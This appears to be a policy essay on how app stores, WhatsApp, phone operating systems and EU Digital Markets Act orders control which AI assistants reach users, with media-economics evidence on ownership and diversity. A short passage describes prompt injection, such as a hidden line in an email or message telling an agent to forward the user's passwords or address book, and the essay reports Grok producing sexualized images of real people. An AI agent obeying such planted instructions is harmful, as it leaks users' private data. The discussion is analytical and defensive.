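Google tells developers to make sure their AI apps don't generate "offensive content", and Apple's general rules ban discriminatory and mean-spirited material. Neither company requires political balance or takes a position on Taiwan or abortion in its rules for AI apps. But a developer can't know exactly what a reviewer will reject, and one rejected update can hold up a small company for days. The safest course is to make the assistant refuse more than the rules require. Nobody has measured how often developers do this.

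### Grok's images in January 2026

At the start of 2026, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X had dealt with the problem. They argued that the images broke the stores' rules, and pointed out that the companies had quickly removed apps that tracked immigration agents.

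X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. Days later, the company announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Apple and Google left both apps in their stores that month.

Governments were pressing X at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. The threat of removal may have contributed to the changes, but the timing doesn't distinguish its effect from that of other causes.

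The episode suggests that a store's power depends on whom it would be used against. Apple had removed ICEBlock, a single developer's app, on the day the attorney general demanded it. Removing X would have cut off new downloads of a major social network whose owner had close ties to the US government. xAI was already suing Apple, accusing it of favoring ChatGPT. A small company whose app generated the same kind of images would probably have had less time to fix it.

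### How a rule for an app reaches the model

Store rules apply to the app, so the operator has to decide how to make the model comply. For example, a startup might build a companion app on an open model that a volunteer has altered to stop refusing requests. Neither the original developer nor the volunteer agreed to Google's policy, but the startup is still responsible for every reply. It can write a stricter system prompt, filter the output or switch to a more restrained model, without changing the original weights for anyone else.

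If enough operators prefer models that pass app store review without extra work, developers who want those customers have a reason to train the stores' restrictions into the weights. Those restrictions would then also affect people who run the model at home. This is plausible but unproven, and customers outside the app stores, such as hospitals and roleplay websites, give developers reasons to train models differently.

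Social networks have responded to app store rules by restricting content either only in the app or everywhere. When Parler returned to iPhones in 2021, it hid posts it labeled hateful from the iPhone app but left them readable on its website. Tumblr, a blogging service, banned adult content everywhere in December 2018, weeks after Apple had removed its app over images of child abuse. A later owner gave the app stores' rules as one reason for not reversing the ban. Like Parler, an AI company can offer one assistant through the stores and a less restricted one on the web, but it then has to test and maintain both.

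Some phone apps run open models directly, and users download the weights after the app has passed review. Apple requires small programs inside an app, such as mini apps and game emulators, to follow store rules, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*. Weights are more like data than programs, so it isn't clear that this rule covers them. Google's policy is broader because it applies to what an app generates, regardless of where the model came from.

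An assistant on a website needs no app store approval, pays no store commission, and is constrained only by the law and its hosting company. Anyone with a browser can use it, so a store's refusal is much less serious for an assistant than for a game. The website loses visibility in the store, though, and can't do as much on the phone as an installed app. The reduced phone access matters a great deal for an agent that has to read messages and book taxis, but little for a conversation about a war.

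### The stores' defense

Apple and Google defend their control as protection against fraud, harm to children and misuse of personal data. Google says that in 2022 it kept 1.4 million apps out of Play for violating its policies and blocked 173,000 accounts belonging to bad developers. In its own survey, Google found more than 50 times as much malware in apps people installed from the internet as in apps from Play.

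These are Google's figures, and the malware comparison is with the open internet, not with a rival store that vets its apps. Still, most people can't inspect an app for malicious code, and an AI agent with access to someone's email and bank account could do more damage than a fake game. These are strong reasons to scan apps and check who made them, but they don't justify a 27 percent fee on purchases made elsewhere. Donato's order shows that a store can admit rivals and still charge them for a security review.

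Child safety is the best argument for rules about content as well. A parent can't predict what a chatbot will say to a child, and laws usually take effect long after the harm. But the stores have enforced their rules unevenly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found dozens of apps in the two stores that could digitally undress people in photographs, although both companies ban such apps.

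Privacy rules like Apple's for AI interfere least with a model's values, since they require apps to explain data sharing and get users' permission but don't restrict the model's answers. The argument that store rules protect users is weakest for vague bans on offensive material. People disagree about what is offensive, yet the stores apply one standard to more than a billion users. Such a ban does little to protect an adult who wants a blunt, devout, or radical assistant.

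### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Meta first barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, then allowed them for a fee. AI companies had been using the WhatsApp Business API, which connects businesses' systems to WhatsApp, to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reached more than 50 million people this way.

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business service. Meta said it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers and hadn't planned for the volume of messages chatbots were sending. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reported that the ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. A shop could still answer customers with a bot built on Alibaba's Qwen, but a startup couldn't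 offer the same model as a general-purpose assistant.

In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. The authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January. The European Commission had opened its own case in December, which at first excluded Italy.

On March 4, 2026, Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April, the Commission objected that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reported that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures.

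On June 9, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, which included free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Commission has used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

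Meta announced an appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". It has a point about the price, because the order gives OpenAI free use of a service that costs Meta money to run and that a small hotel may have to pay for. But Meta also competes with the companies it was charging. In its full decision, the Commission rejected the arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

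OpenAI could send its WhatsApp users to an app that hundreds of millions of people already had. A newcomer such as Luzia, a Spanish assistant that started out on WhatsApp, had more to lose. The Commission acted early because it feared that small companies would be gone before it finished its investigation.

The Commission's reasoning may not help AI assistants on every platform. It relied on the fact that Meta had developed the service for outside companies and had let assistants use it before shutting them out. If a distributor has never opened its product to rivals, regulators have no earlier terms to restore.

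The order also applies only in Europe. It lets startups once again offer open models in WhatsApp with very different values from Meta AI's, but it doesn't change what users see first. Meta AI has its own button in the app, while people have to find a rival and start a chat with it.

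## How far do phones decide which assistant people use?

Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all phones, and both have assistants of their own. They have had limited power over which chatbot people talk to, as ChatGPT's growth shows, because any chatbot can answer a typed question. But they have much more power over which agents can act for people, because an assistant can read a message in another app or order a taxi only if the operating system allows it.

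### What an assistant needs from a phone

Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, writes in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that an assistant needs four kinds of access. Scott Morton takes the categories from the European Commission and describes Android as it was in mid-2026.

The user has to be able to summon the assistant. On Android, holding down the home button or the bar that replaces it opens Google's tools on top of the current screen. The user can also say "Hey Google", which a dedicated low-power processor listens for all the time. Google hasn't let other companies' assistants use that processor.

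The assistant also needs context, meaning what is on the screen and what the user's other apps contain. Android has AppSearch, a central index of data that apps store on the phone. Only the phone's default assistant can use this index, and only one app can be the default at a time.

To carry out tasks, an assistant has to work inside other apps. A developer can publish a list of an app's functions, such as "send a message", for assistants to call directly. Otherwise the assistant can operate the app in a hidden window by reading its screen and tapping its buttons. Google has reserved both methods for Gemini.

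Finally, an assistant needs the phone's resources. It has to keep working in the background, and some of its work may run on the phone's own chips. Google's small model, Gemini Nano, comes preinstalled on many Android phones and runs inside a system service that Google controls.

A task usually needs all four kinds of access, so small disadvantages compound. In an invented example where each task has four steps and failures are independent, Gemini gets each step right 98 percent of the time and completes 0.98⁴, or 92 percent, of its tasks. A rival that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes only 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Few people would rely on an assistant that fails about one time in three. If the phone blocks the rival from one of the steps, the rival can't complete any of these tasks.

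### Booking a taxi from a chat

Suppose a friend sends an Android user the address of a restaurant where they could meet. The user holds the home button while the message is open and asks Gemini for a taxi. Gemini reads the address from the screen and gets the pickup point from the phone's location. It then either calls a function in the taxi app or opens the app in a hidden window, types in the address and picks a car. The user can keep chatting until it is time to approve the fare.

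The table compares this with a rival assistant the user has installed as an ordinary app. The last column shows what the European Commission has ordered Google to allow in the EU.

| Step | Gemini | Rival app in mid-2026 | Rival app in the EU by August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summon the assistant | Hold the home button or say "Hey Google" | Leave the chat and open the app | The same button, or the rival's own wake word |
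| Find the address | Reads it from the screen | The user pastes it or shares a screenshot | Can read it from the screen with the user's consent |
| Order the taxi | Calls or operates the taxi app | Can open the taxi app for the user to finish | The same methods as Gemini, possibly after certification |
| Follow the booking | Keeps working in the background | Android may pause the app | The same background access as Gemini |

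The user can get around the first two problems with a little effort. Making the rival the default assistant also helps, because the default assistant gets access to AppSearch. But the rival still can't press the buttons in the taxi app, and the user can't fix that by copying and pasting.

An app built on an open model has the same problems, however good the model is and however closely its values match the user's. If the model runs on the phone, the app also doesn't get the special treatment that Android gives Gemini Nano.

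Assistants can avoid the phone's restrictions. A taxi company can let them send orders straight to its servers through a system such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to outside services. Google uses this method too. Android Authority listed Canva, OpenTable and Instacart as services that Gemini could reach this way, with Adobe and Spotify to follow. An agent with a computer in the cloud, such as OpenAI's Dots, could instead book through the taxi company's website once the user had logged in.

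These routes work well for a task that starts with a typed request, but less well when the necessary information is in a private chat on the phone, because the user has to copy it. Copying takes only a few seconds, but small differences can decide which product people choose when two are otherwise alike, as Allcott and colleagues found with search engines.

An assistant doesn't need this access to discuss abortion or a war. But the company that controls the phone's software can still influence which assistant people ask about these topics, because someone who books taxis with Gemini may find it easiest to ask Gemini other questions too. How often this happens is unclear.

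### Siri AI and Google's model

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini. They gave no price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, according to court records. Apple apparently gets one of the world's best models for about a twentieth of what it charges for that default position. The payments aren't directly comparable, though, because Google's is a share of the advertising revenue it earns from Safari's users.

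Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it with iOS 27 in September, a few days before Christoffel's *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (2026) was published. At first it worked only in English. An update in late October added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026), the assistant can find personal information and carry out tasks with several steps. According to ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026), it also recognizes what is on the screen and works across apps, and its underlying models are Apple's own, developed in collaboration with Google.

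Apple therefore sets Siri AI's values. It decides how to adapt Google's model, what standing instructions to give it, what to filter and which apps it may use. The companies' joint announcement also said that Apple's AI would keep running on Apple's devices and servers. If so, Google can't change Siri AI's answers overnight by rewriting a prompt, the way xAI changed Grok's. Apple could also switch suppliers without most users noticing.

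But Google's training may still influence what Siri AI says, just as DeepSeek's training affects R1 when another company runs it. If Apple changed the model little, the assistants built into the two main phone systems would have similar values despite having separate owners. Testers could check this by giving both assistants the same contested requests. Scott Morton has a different concern, and thinks regulators should investigate whether the partnership might weaken competition between AI services in Europe.

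iPhone owners who dislike Siri AI can install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as an ordinary app. Apple has offered some closer connections, starting in December 2024, when it let Siri pass a question to ChatGPT with the user's permission. OpenAI sets the values of such a reply, but Apple decides when to offer it. A year later, after Japan passed a law on smartphone competition, Apple let iPhone owners there use the side button to open another company's voice assistant. This makes a rival easier to summon, but doesn't let it operate other apps.

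The Commission complains that Apple wanted to keep the deeper access in iOS 27 for itself. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that under Apple's plan no agent except Siri AI "would have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

### Samsung phones and Windows computers

Samsung's phones run Android, but Samsung can add its own functions and decide which assistants can use them. In February 2026 it announced that its Galaxy S26 phones would open Perplexity when the user said "Hey Plex", and that Perplexity would work inside several Samsung apps. Gemini remained available on the same phones. Samsung gave Perplexity much more access than Motorola had, since Motorola had only preinstalled the app. But a rival gets this kind of access only if a phone maker wants to work with it, and a volunteer project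 has little to offer Samsung.

Windows is more open to outside assistants. An ordinary Windows program can usually read the user's files, capture the screen and control the mouse, so an agent built on an open model could order a taxi on a website without special permission from Microsoft. The EU has also designated Windows under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), so Microsoft has to give rivals the same access to Windows as its own services have. Microsoft still promotes its own assistant, Copilot, on the taskbar and with a special key on many new keyboards.

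### What the EU ordered Google to open

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android as its own services have. The Commission relied on the Digital Markets Act, which requires designated platforms to provide such access for free. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which also lists 11 functions covered by the decision.

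| Kind of access | Function | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Summoning | Holding the home button | No |
| Summoning | A wake word that works at any time | No |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Context | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting | Functions that apps offer to assistants | Yes |
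| Acting | Operating apps through their screens | Yes |
| Acting | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Resources | Using models already built into Android | No |
| Resources | Installing and running other models | No |
| Resources | Working in the background | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the 32 pages of measures, counts 12 functions, down from 13 in the April draft. The Commission counts 11, which is the better figure to use. The counts seem to differ because the functions are classified differently. The analysis lists integration with Google's own services separately, while the Commission includes access to apps such as Gmail, Calendar and Maps under functions that apps offer to assistants. The analysis also marks proactive suggestions as dropped, but the Commission still describes them as part of another function.

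Google has to provide all this for free, including on phones made by other companies. It can't require a rival to be the default assistant before giving it access, or add unnecessary steps for users. When Google adds something new to one of these functions, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

Google must include most of the measures in the next major version of Android, and by August 1, 2027 at the latest. The April draft would have required most of the functions by January 1, 2027. Google has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. That change could matter for the diversity of values, because it would make it easy to use one assistant for ordering taxis and another for religious or political questions.

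Open models gain most from the right to install other models on the phone. A developer could install one under the same conditions for hardware access and background running as Google's own models, and let other apps share it. A church's app and a newspaper's app could then both use a model adapted by a national project, without each storing its own copy of several gigabytes. The measures make an exception for capabilities available only to internal parts of the operating system, and a broad reading of that exception could leave Google's models with an advantage.

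Rivals also get equal access to the models already on the phone, including Gemini Nano. Using Google's model would save a small developer a lot of work, but Google's training would then shape the developer's assistant. Many assistants could have different names and prompts but run on the same model.

The EU order doesn't stop phone makers from preinstalling an assistant or selling the default position, so a user who never looks at the settings will still get whichever assistant the phone maker chose. The order also applies only in the EU. In the United States, Judge Mehta's order restricts Google's contracts for distributing Gemini but doesn't require access to these Android functions.

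### Who decides which assistants qualify

Google may require certification for five of the functions, including all three that let an assistant act. A rival assistant could therefore get the home button, a wake word and live input from the screen without certification, but might need it to order a taxi.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by February 1, 2027, and must publish final terms and start accepting applications by May 1. It must decide on each application within four weeks. The conditions can cover privacy, security and system integrity, but Google can't add commercial ones.

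Some of the conditions are vague. Wolters Kluwer reports that an assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on the user's intentions, and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer may have to keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing how well the assistant resists them. People could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant is hardened enough, while a regulator can easily check whether a program has permission to use the microphone.

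Independent organizations will also be able to issue certificates. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, object that these organizations could admit apps without Google's oversight. But Wolters Kluwer cites the paragraph of the measures that lets Google approve the organizations, revoke certificates and appoint the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. On this reading, Google keeps much control over its competitors.

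None of the reported conditions concerns a model's politics, and a security rule gives Google no obvious reason to check what an assistant says about Taiwan. But Google may have a reason to check which instructions the assistant refuses. A secure agent has to reject some, such as a hidden line in an email that tells it to forward the user's passwords, and most users would want it to. A certifier might also worry about an assistant that will order prescription drugs from abroad or message hundreds of strangers at its user's request. A model altered to stop refusing requests could easily fail certification, even if the user had picked it for that reason.

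The conditions are more likely to exclude small projects than to change their opinions. A large company can pay people to monitor vulnerabilities and document tests, but a few volunteers may not be able to. Requiring advanced reasoning could also rule out small models that run entirely on a phone, although these are the safest choice for people who don't want a company to hold their data.

Open models also complicate certification because they are easy to change. Google or another certifier would approve an assistant, but the assistant's behavior depends partly on the model it runs. If users could load any model they liked, testing the assistant with one model would reveal little about how it behaves with another. A nonprofit could perhaps get a certificate for an app with a fixed list of models, and small projects could ask to be on that list. The nonprofit would then be a distributor itself,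 able to leave models out.

Much of this may depend on an exception. Kleidermacher and Liderman say the Commission requires Google to let users bypass certification and give any app even the most sensitive access. The Commission's public summary mentions only that users decide which assistants get access. A small project can manage without a certificate if the bypass is simple, but only the most determined users will click through several alarming warnings.

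The Commission had been stricter with Apple in March 2025, when it specified how iPhones must work with other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices. It held that a platform's owner can't choose which outside companies benefit. Wolters Kluwer thinks the new certification system contradicts that decision, and that the likely reason is that the Commission regards AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That seems a good reason for some kind of test, but it doesn't explain why a competitor should have so much influence over it.

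The final measures may also be harder to enforce than the draft. In several places, the draft required Google to open specific programming interfaces, which outsiders can test. The final version more often requires an equivalent result and leaves the method to Google. It also makes fewer of Google's progress reports public automatically, so rivals will have less information to support complaints.

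### The case for the measures and the security objections

Scott Morton's case for the measures starts from the fact that most people carry one phone. A company that can't reach them properly on that phone can't easily reach them on another, so the owner of the operating system can make its own assistant look better by making the others worse. Google's assistant would then have more users, and Google could use their requests to improve it further. In search, regulators and courts spent more than a decade on Google's conduct without restoring much competition. Scott Morton therefore wants them to act before one company dominates AI services, and expects a fair market to attract AI investment to Europe.

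This argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots. Scott Morton finds it hard to see how a rival could be attractive if it can't act in other apps, but hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT without that ability. Google's Kleidermacher and Liderman similarly say that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services on Android every day. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition in AI may be more robust than it was in search when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. But the four kinds of access matter mainly for carrying out tasks, so competition among chatbots can be strong even if competition among agents is weak.

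Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that the Commission has underestimated fraud. They worry most about the functions that don't need certification, because a malicious app could use the microphone and screen to spy on someone. The Commission requires apps to get the same user consent as Google's own services, so the access shouldn't be secret. But criminals often persuade people to grant permissions they don't understand. A screen can show bank balances and private messages, so it is odd that the Commission treats live access to it as less sensitive than changing the phone's brightness.

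They also warn about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take control of an agent. This is a serious problem for any assistant that reads untrusted text and can spend money. In the taxi example, a message could contain an instruction to send the user's address book to a stranger. But Gemini faces the same danger, so the risk is a reason to test every agent, including Google's.

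Other parts of Google's case are weaker. Most of its fraud figures concern scam calls, texts, phishing and deepfakes, which don't depend on rival assistants getting more access to Android. Twelve security specialists, whom Google calls independent, signed the post, but several work for companies that test or certify products and could gain business from stricter requirements. Google is right that it knows more than outsiders about attacks on Android, but it profits when people stay with Gemini.

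Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the draft in May, although the measures were for Google's system. It warned about accidental recordings by assistants that listen for a wake word, access to personal data, and agents that change things in apps or on the phone. It also said the draft conflicted with the EU's cybersecurity laws. The same article of the DMA requires Apple to provide equal access to iOS, so Apple had a direct interest in keeping the requirements for Android modest.

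Some safeguards would protect users without favoring anyone's assistant. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* announced a record of which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. Android could keep that record for both Gemini and its rivals, ask for approval before any assistant makes a payment, and stop an assistant that behaves suspiciously. These measures address theft and spying directly, and none requires Google to judge whether a competitor's model is good enough.

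### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Apple was still withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU when iOS 27.2 came out in late October 2026 (Nicolas, 2026, *Siri AI*). Europeans can use it on Macs and Apple's Vision headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the Mac or the headset, so Apple has a duty to give rivals the same access only on its phones and tablets.

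Apple blames the Commission, saying in June that regulators had rejected every solution it proposed, including a plan to open its system gradually over 18 months. It argued that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the law would give any assistant direct access to personal data without essential protections. Regnier replied the next day that the decision was Apple's alone and that nothing in the law stopped it from launching new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit.

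The two sides disagree about what Apple offered, but their accounts of the law are compatible. Apple may launch Siri AI in the EU at any time if rivals get equal access to the functions Siri AI uses, but it doesn't want to launch on those terms.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter in a call with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30, but the block continued (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August the Commission published its own questions and answers, which gave a rather different account from Apple's, according to Lefebvre (2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

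The decision on Android gives Apple one reasonable complaint. Google got more than a year to open most of the functions and about two years for simultaneous wake words, and Gemini can stay on European phones in the meantime. If Apple's 18 months had started with the release of iOS 27, they would have ended in March 2028, before Google's final deadline. But Gemini was already in use when the Commission acted, whereas Apple was asking to give its own assistant a new advantage and remove it later. By the time Apple removed it, many people might have connected their accounts to Siri AI and got used to the assistant.

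The certification system could make a compromise easier, since it lets a platform check assistants before they get the most sensitive access. Apple would probably ask for at least as much control as Google received. Until Apple and the Commission agree, Europeans who want an agent on an iPhone have to use one that works mostly through the cloud or inside its own app. Small developers in Europe don't have to compete with Siri AI, but their agents still can't operate a taxi app.

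## Do fewer distributors mean fewer values?

Fewer distributors can still offer a wide range of values. A company that owns several radio stations can have more reason to serve minority tastes than rivals with one station each, and the same could be true of a company with one large assistant. But new owners have changed the politics of television channels with little reaction from viewers, and a company that offers several outlooks can stop offering them.

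### Why rivals can all make the same choice

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner argued that a monopoly could give radio listeners more variety than competition. A new station may earn more from half of a large audience than from all of a small one, so it copies the most popular program. A company that owned both stations would only take listeners from itself by copying, so it would use the second station to attract people who don't like the first. *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting* (Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup, 2006) illustrates the argument with numbers that apply equally well to AI assistants.

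Suppose 70 percent of users want an assistant with value profile A, 20 percent want B and 10 percent want C, and people only use an assistant with the profile they want. Companies enter the market one at a time, and each offers the one profile that would get it the most users. Companies with the same profile split its users equally. The first three companies choose A, because even a third of A's users is 23.3 percent of the total, more than the 20 percent who want B. A fourth company would get only 17.5 percent with A, so it offers B. C is certain to appear only once there are ten companies. A single company that offered all three profiles would serve everyone.

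The two measures of diversity rank these two cases in opposite order. With three rivals, the effective number of value-setters, N, is 3, but the average distance between two users' assistants, D, is 0 because every assistant has profile A. With one company offering all three profiles, N is 1, and D is 0.46 if the profiles differ on everything.

Steiner's result depends on people refusing anything but their first choice. Beebe (1977) published counterexamples in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*. Suppose a third of viewers prefer sport, a third news and a third documentaries, but all of them would watch a game show if nothing better was on. Two rival channels would both show the game show, since half of all viewers is more than a third. A monopolist wouldn't offer more variety either, because it would need only one channel, showing the program that everyone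 will accept, as Wildman and Owen point out in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*.

Assistants probably resemble Beebe's game show more than Steiner's radio stations, because someone who dislikes ChatGPT's outlook on religion can still use it to fix a spreadsheet. Suppose 20 percent of users want profile B, but only a quarter of them would leave if the assistant offered only profile A. Its owner then gains 5 percent of users by adding B, while a newcomer offering B could win all 20 percent.

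How an assistant makes money also affects which values it favors. Anderson and colleagues imagine an audience that is 51 percent young and 49 percent old, with each young viewer worth three times as much to advertisers. Three rival channels would then all make programs for the young. An assistant funded by sales fees could similarly favor the values of people who shop a lot. Subscriptions can help minorities, because people with strong preferences can pay more. If the users who want C would pay three times as much as everyone else, they would bring in as much revenue as 30 percent of users paying the ordinary price, and the third company would choose C.

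### How cheap open models change the result

Steiner wrote about radio, where frequencies were scarce. Nothing similar limits the number of assistants, so companies can keep entering the market as long as they cover their costs. Let F be the percentage of users a company needs to break even. If s percent of users want a profile, the number of companies that can offer it is

n = s / F, rounded down.

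A profile therefore gets its first company when F falls to s. F is the cost of the model plus the cost of reaching users through advertising, default payments or store fees. The numbers below are invented.

| Cost of the model | Cost of reaching users | F | Companies offering A | Companies offering B | Companies offering C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
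| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

A cheap open model is enough to get B onto the market, but C would stay off it even if the model were free, because reaching users costs 12 and only 10 percent of them want C. Serving those people also requires cheaper distribution, such as the equal access to Android that the EU has ordered. Anderson and colleagues suggest a different remedy for television, a public broadcaster that serves the viewers commercial channels neglect. A national assistant could do the same for a religious or linguistic minority, provided it didn't copy A to get more users.

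Newcomers can also increase variety without winning any users. In the second row, a newcomer needs 13 percent of users and could get 20 percent by offering B. If a large assistant adds B first, the newcomer can expect only half of those users, which is too few. The large company has a good reason to do this, since adding a profile may require little more than a system prompt and some testing. People who want B then get it from the company they already use, because somebody else could have built it from an open model.

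### Radio mergers and musical variety

A 1996 law made American radio a good test of Steiner's argument by letting one company own up to eight stations in the largest local markets, twice the earlier limit. Berry and Waldfogel's *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001) compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. Average concentration rose about as much as it would in a market that went from eight equal owners to five.

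The number of formats, such as country or classical, rose almost everywhere, so Berry and Waldfogel looked at whether it rose more where the law allowed more mergers. Markets with more than 30 stations lost nine owners on average and gained 4.2 formats. Markets with fewer than 15 stations lost hardly any owners and gained 2.7. Using these differences in the law, they estimated that each lost owner added about 0.15 formats. That estimate is fragile, since it disappeared in several alternative analyses and one simpler analysis suggested the opposite. The evidence that mergers increased the number of formats per station is much stronger, partly because mergers also slowed the launch of new stations.

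The merged companies didn't vary their stations' formats as widely as they could have. Among pairs of stations with the same owner in the same market, 28 percent had similar but not identical formats, compared with 18 percent of unrelated pairs. The figure was 22 percent for pairs with the same owner in different markets, so a company's expertise in one kind of music explains only part of the pattern. Berry and Waldfogel think clustering formats this way left no gap for a competitor. An assistant's owner might likewise offer several profiles just different enough to discourage newcomers.

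In *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, Sweeting (2010) found less benefit for listeners. Companies that bought a competing music station tended to make it different from the one they already had, as Steiner predicted. But the stations also became more like other companies' stations, so total variety didn't increase.

These studies count musical formats, and some of the new formats were hybrids of two old ones. A radio company also has little reason to care whether people prefer country or jazz, as long as they listen, but it may care a great deal about how they vote.

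### Owners, audiences and political slant

*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) tested whether newspapers follow their readers or their owners. Gentzkow and Shapiro collected phrases that one American party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times, while Democrats said "estate tax" 195 times and Republicans said it 46 times. They then counted such phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers, which had 74 percent of the country's circulation.

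Differences in the politics of local readers explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant. Differences between owners explained about 4 percent, which could have been chance. Newspapers with the same owner still varied in slant with the politics of their towns. To check that the papers hadn't shaped their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance to predict those politics, and the relationship remained. This is good evidence that one owner can supply several outlooks when customers want them.

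But most of the variation had some other cause or was measurement error, and a small average effect of ownership could hide a few owners with strong views. Later researchers have studied how outlets change when they are bought. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) studied 743 American television stations in 2017, when Sinclair Broadcast Group bought ten that produced their own news. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these ten increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, mostly by covering local politics less. Their slant moved to the right by about one standard deviation of slant across stations. Their audiences shrank slightly, though this could be chance.

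Sinclair had a commercial reason as well as a possible political one, because it could make one national segment and show it on all its stations. Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026), in *Media Consolidation*, checked whether other large owners do the same. Sinclair reduced coverage of local events by about 10 percent at the stations it bought, but its competitor Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and a third company, Gray, made no significant difference. Viewers hardly reacted to any of the three, which leaves owners largely free to choose what they air. The data rule out an audience loss of more than about 2.7 percent after a purchase by Sinclair.

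Ownership also had a large effect in France, where Vincent Bolloré, a conservative billionaire, took control of three television channels in 2015. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) classified the political guests in 2.1 million French television and radio shows. The takeover raised the radical right's share of speaking time by 5.5 percentage points, from a starting point of about 7.6 percent on comparable channels. An earlier version of the study (2022) put the increase on Bolloré's news channel, CNews, at nearly 15 points by 2019–20.

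France requires broadcasters to represent a range of political opinion. Cagé and colleagues found a larger shift when they included activists and commentators as well as politicians, so the channels may have used these other guests to get around the rules. A law requiring assistants to be balanced could have the same weakness if regulators measured only refusals, because a company could instead change how the assistant frames its answers.

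Cagé and colleagues also found that outlets with the same owner often favored the same political groups, contrary to what Steiner's argument would suggest. Steiner's owner wants only the largest total audience, but a real one may want influence too. Australian newspapers show how much depends on the owner. Ananyev and Volkova (2024), in *Media ownership and ideological slant*, analyzed 30 million articles around three acquisitions. News Corp's purchase moved papers it already owned to the right. The other two deals moved the papers that changed hands away from conservative slants, according to Scimex's *How have changes in Australia's newspaper industry shaped their content?*

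Changing an assistant's slant should be easier than changing a television channel's. After Bolloré's takeover, the chance that a host stayed with a channel fell by 15 percentage points, from 51 percent, but those who stayed adapted almost completely to the new line. The 2025 version, *Political Bias in the Media*, reports that the new owner hardly had to raise their salaries to get them to comply. A model can't resign, and its owner may only need to change the system prompt. The results can be hard to predict, though, as they were with Grok.

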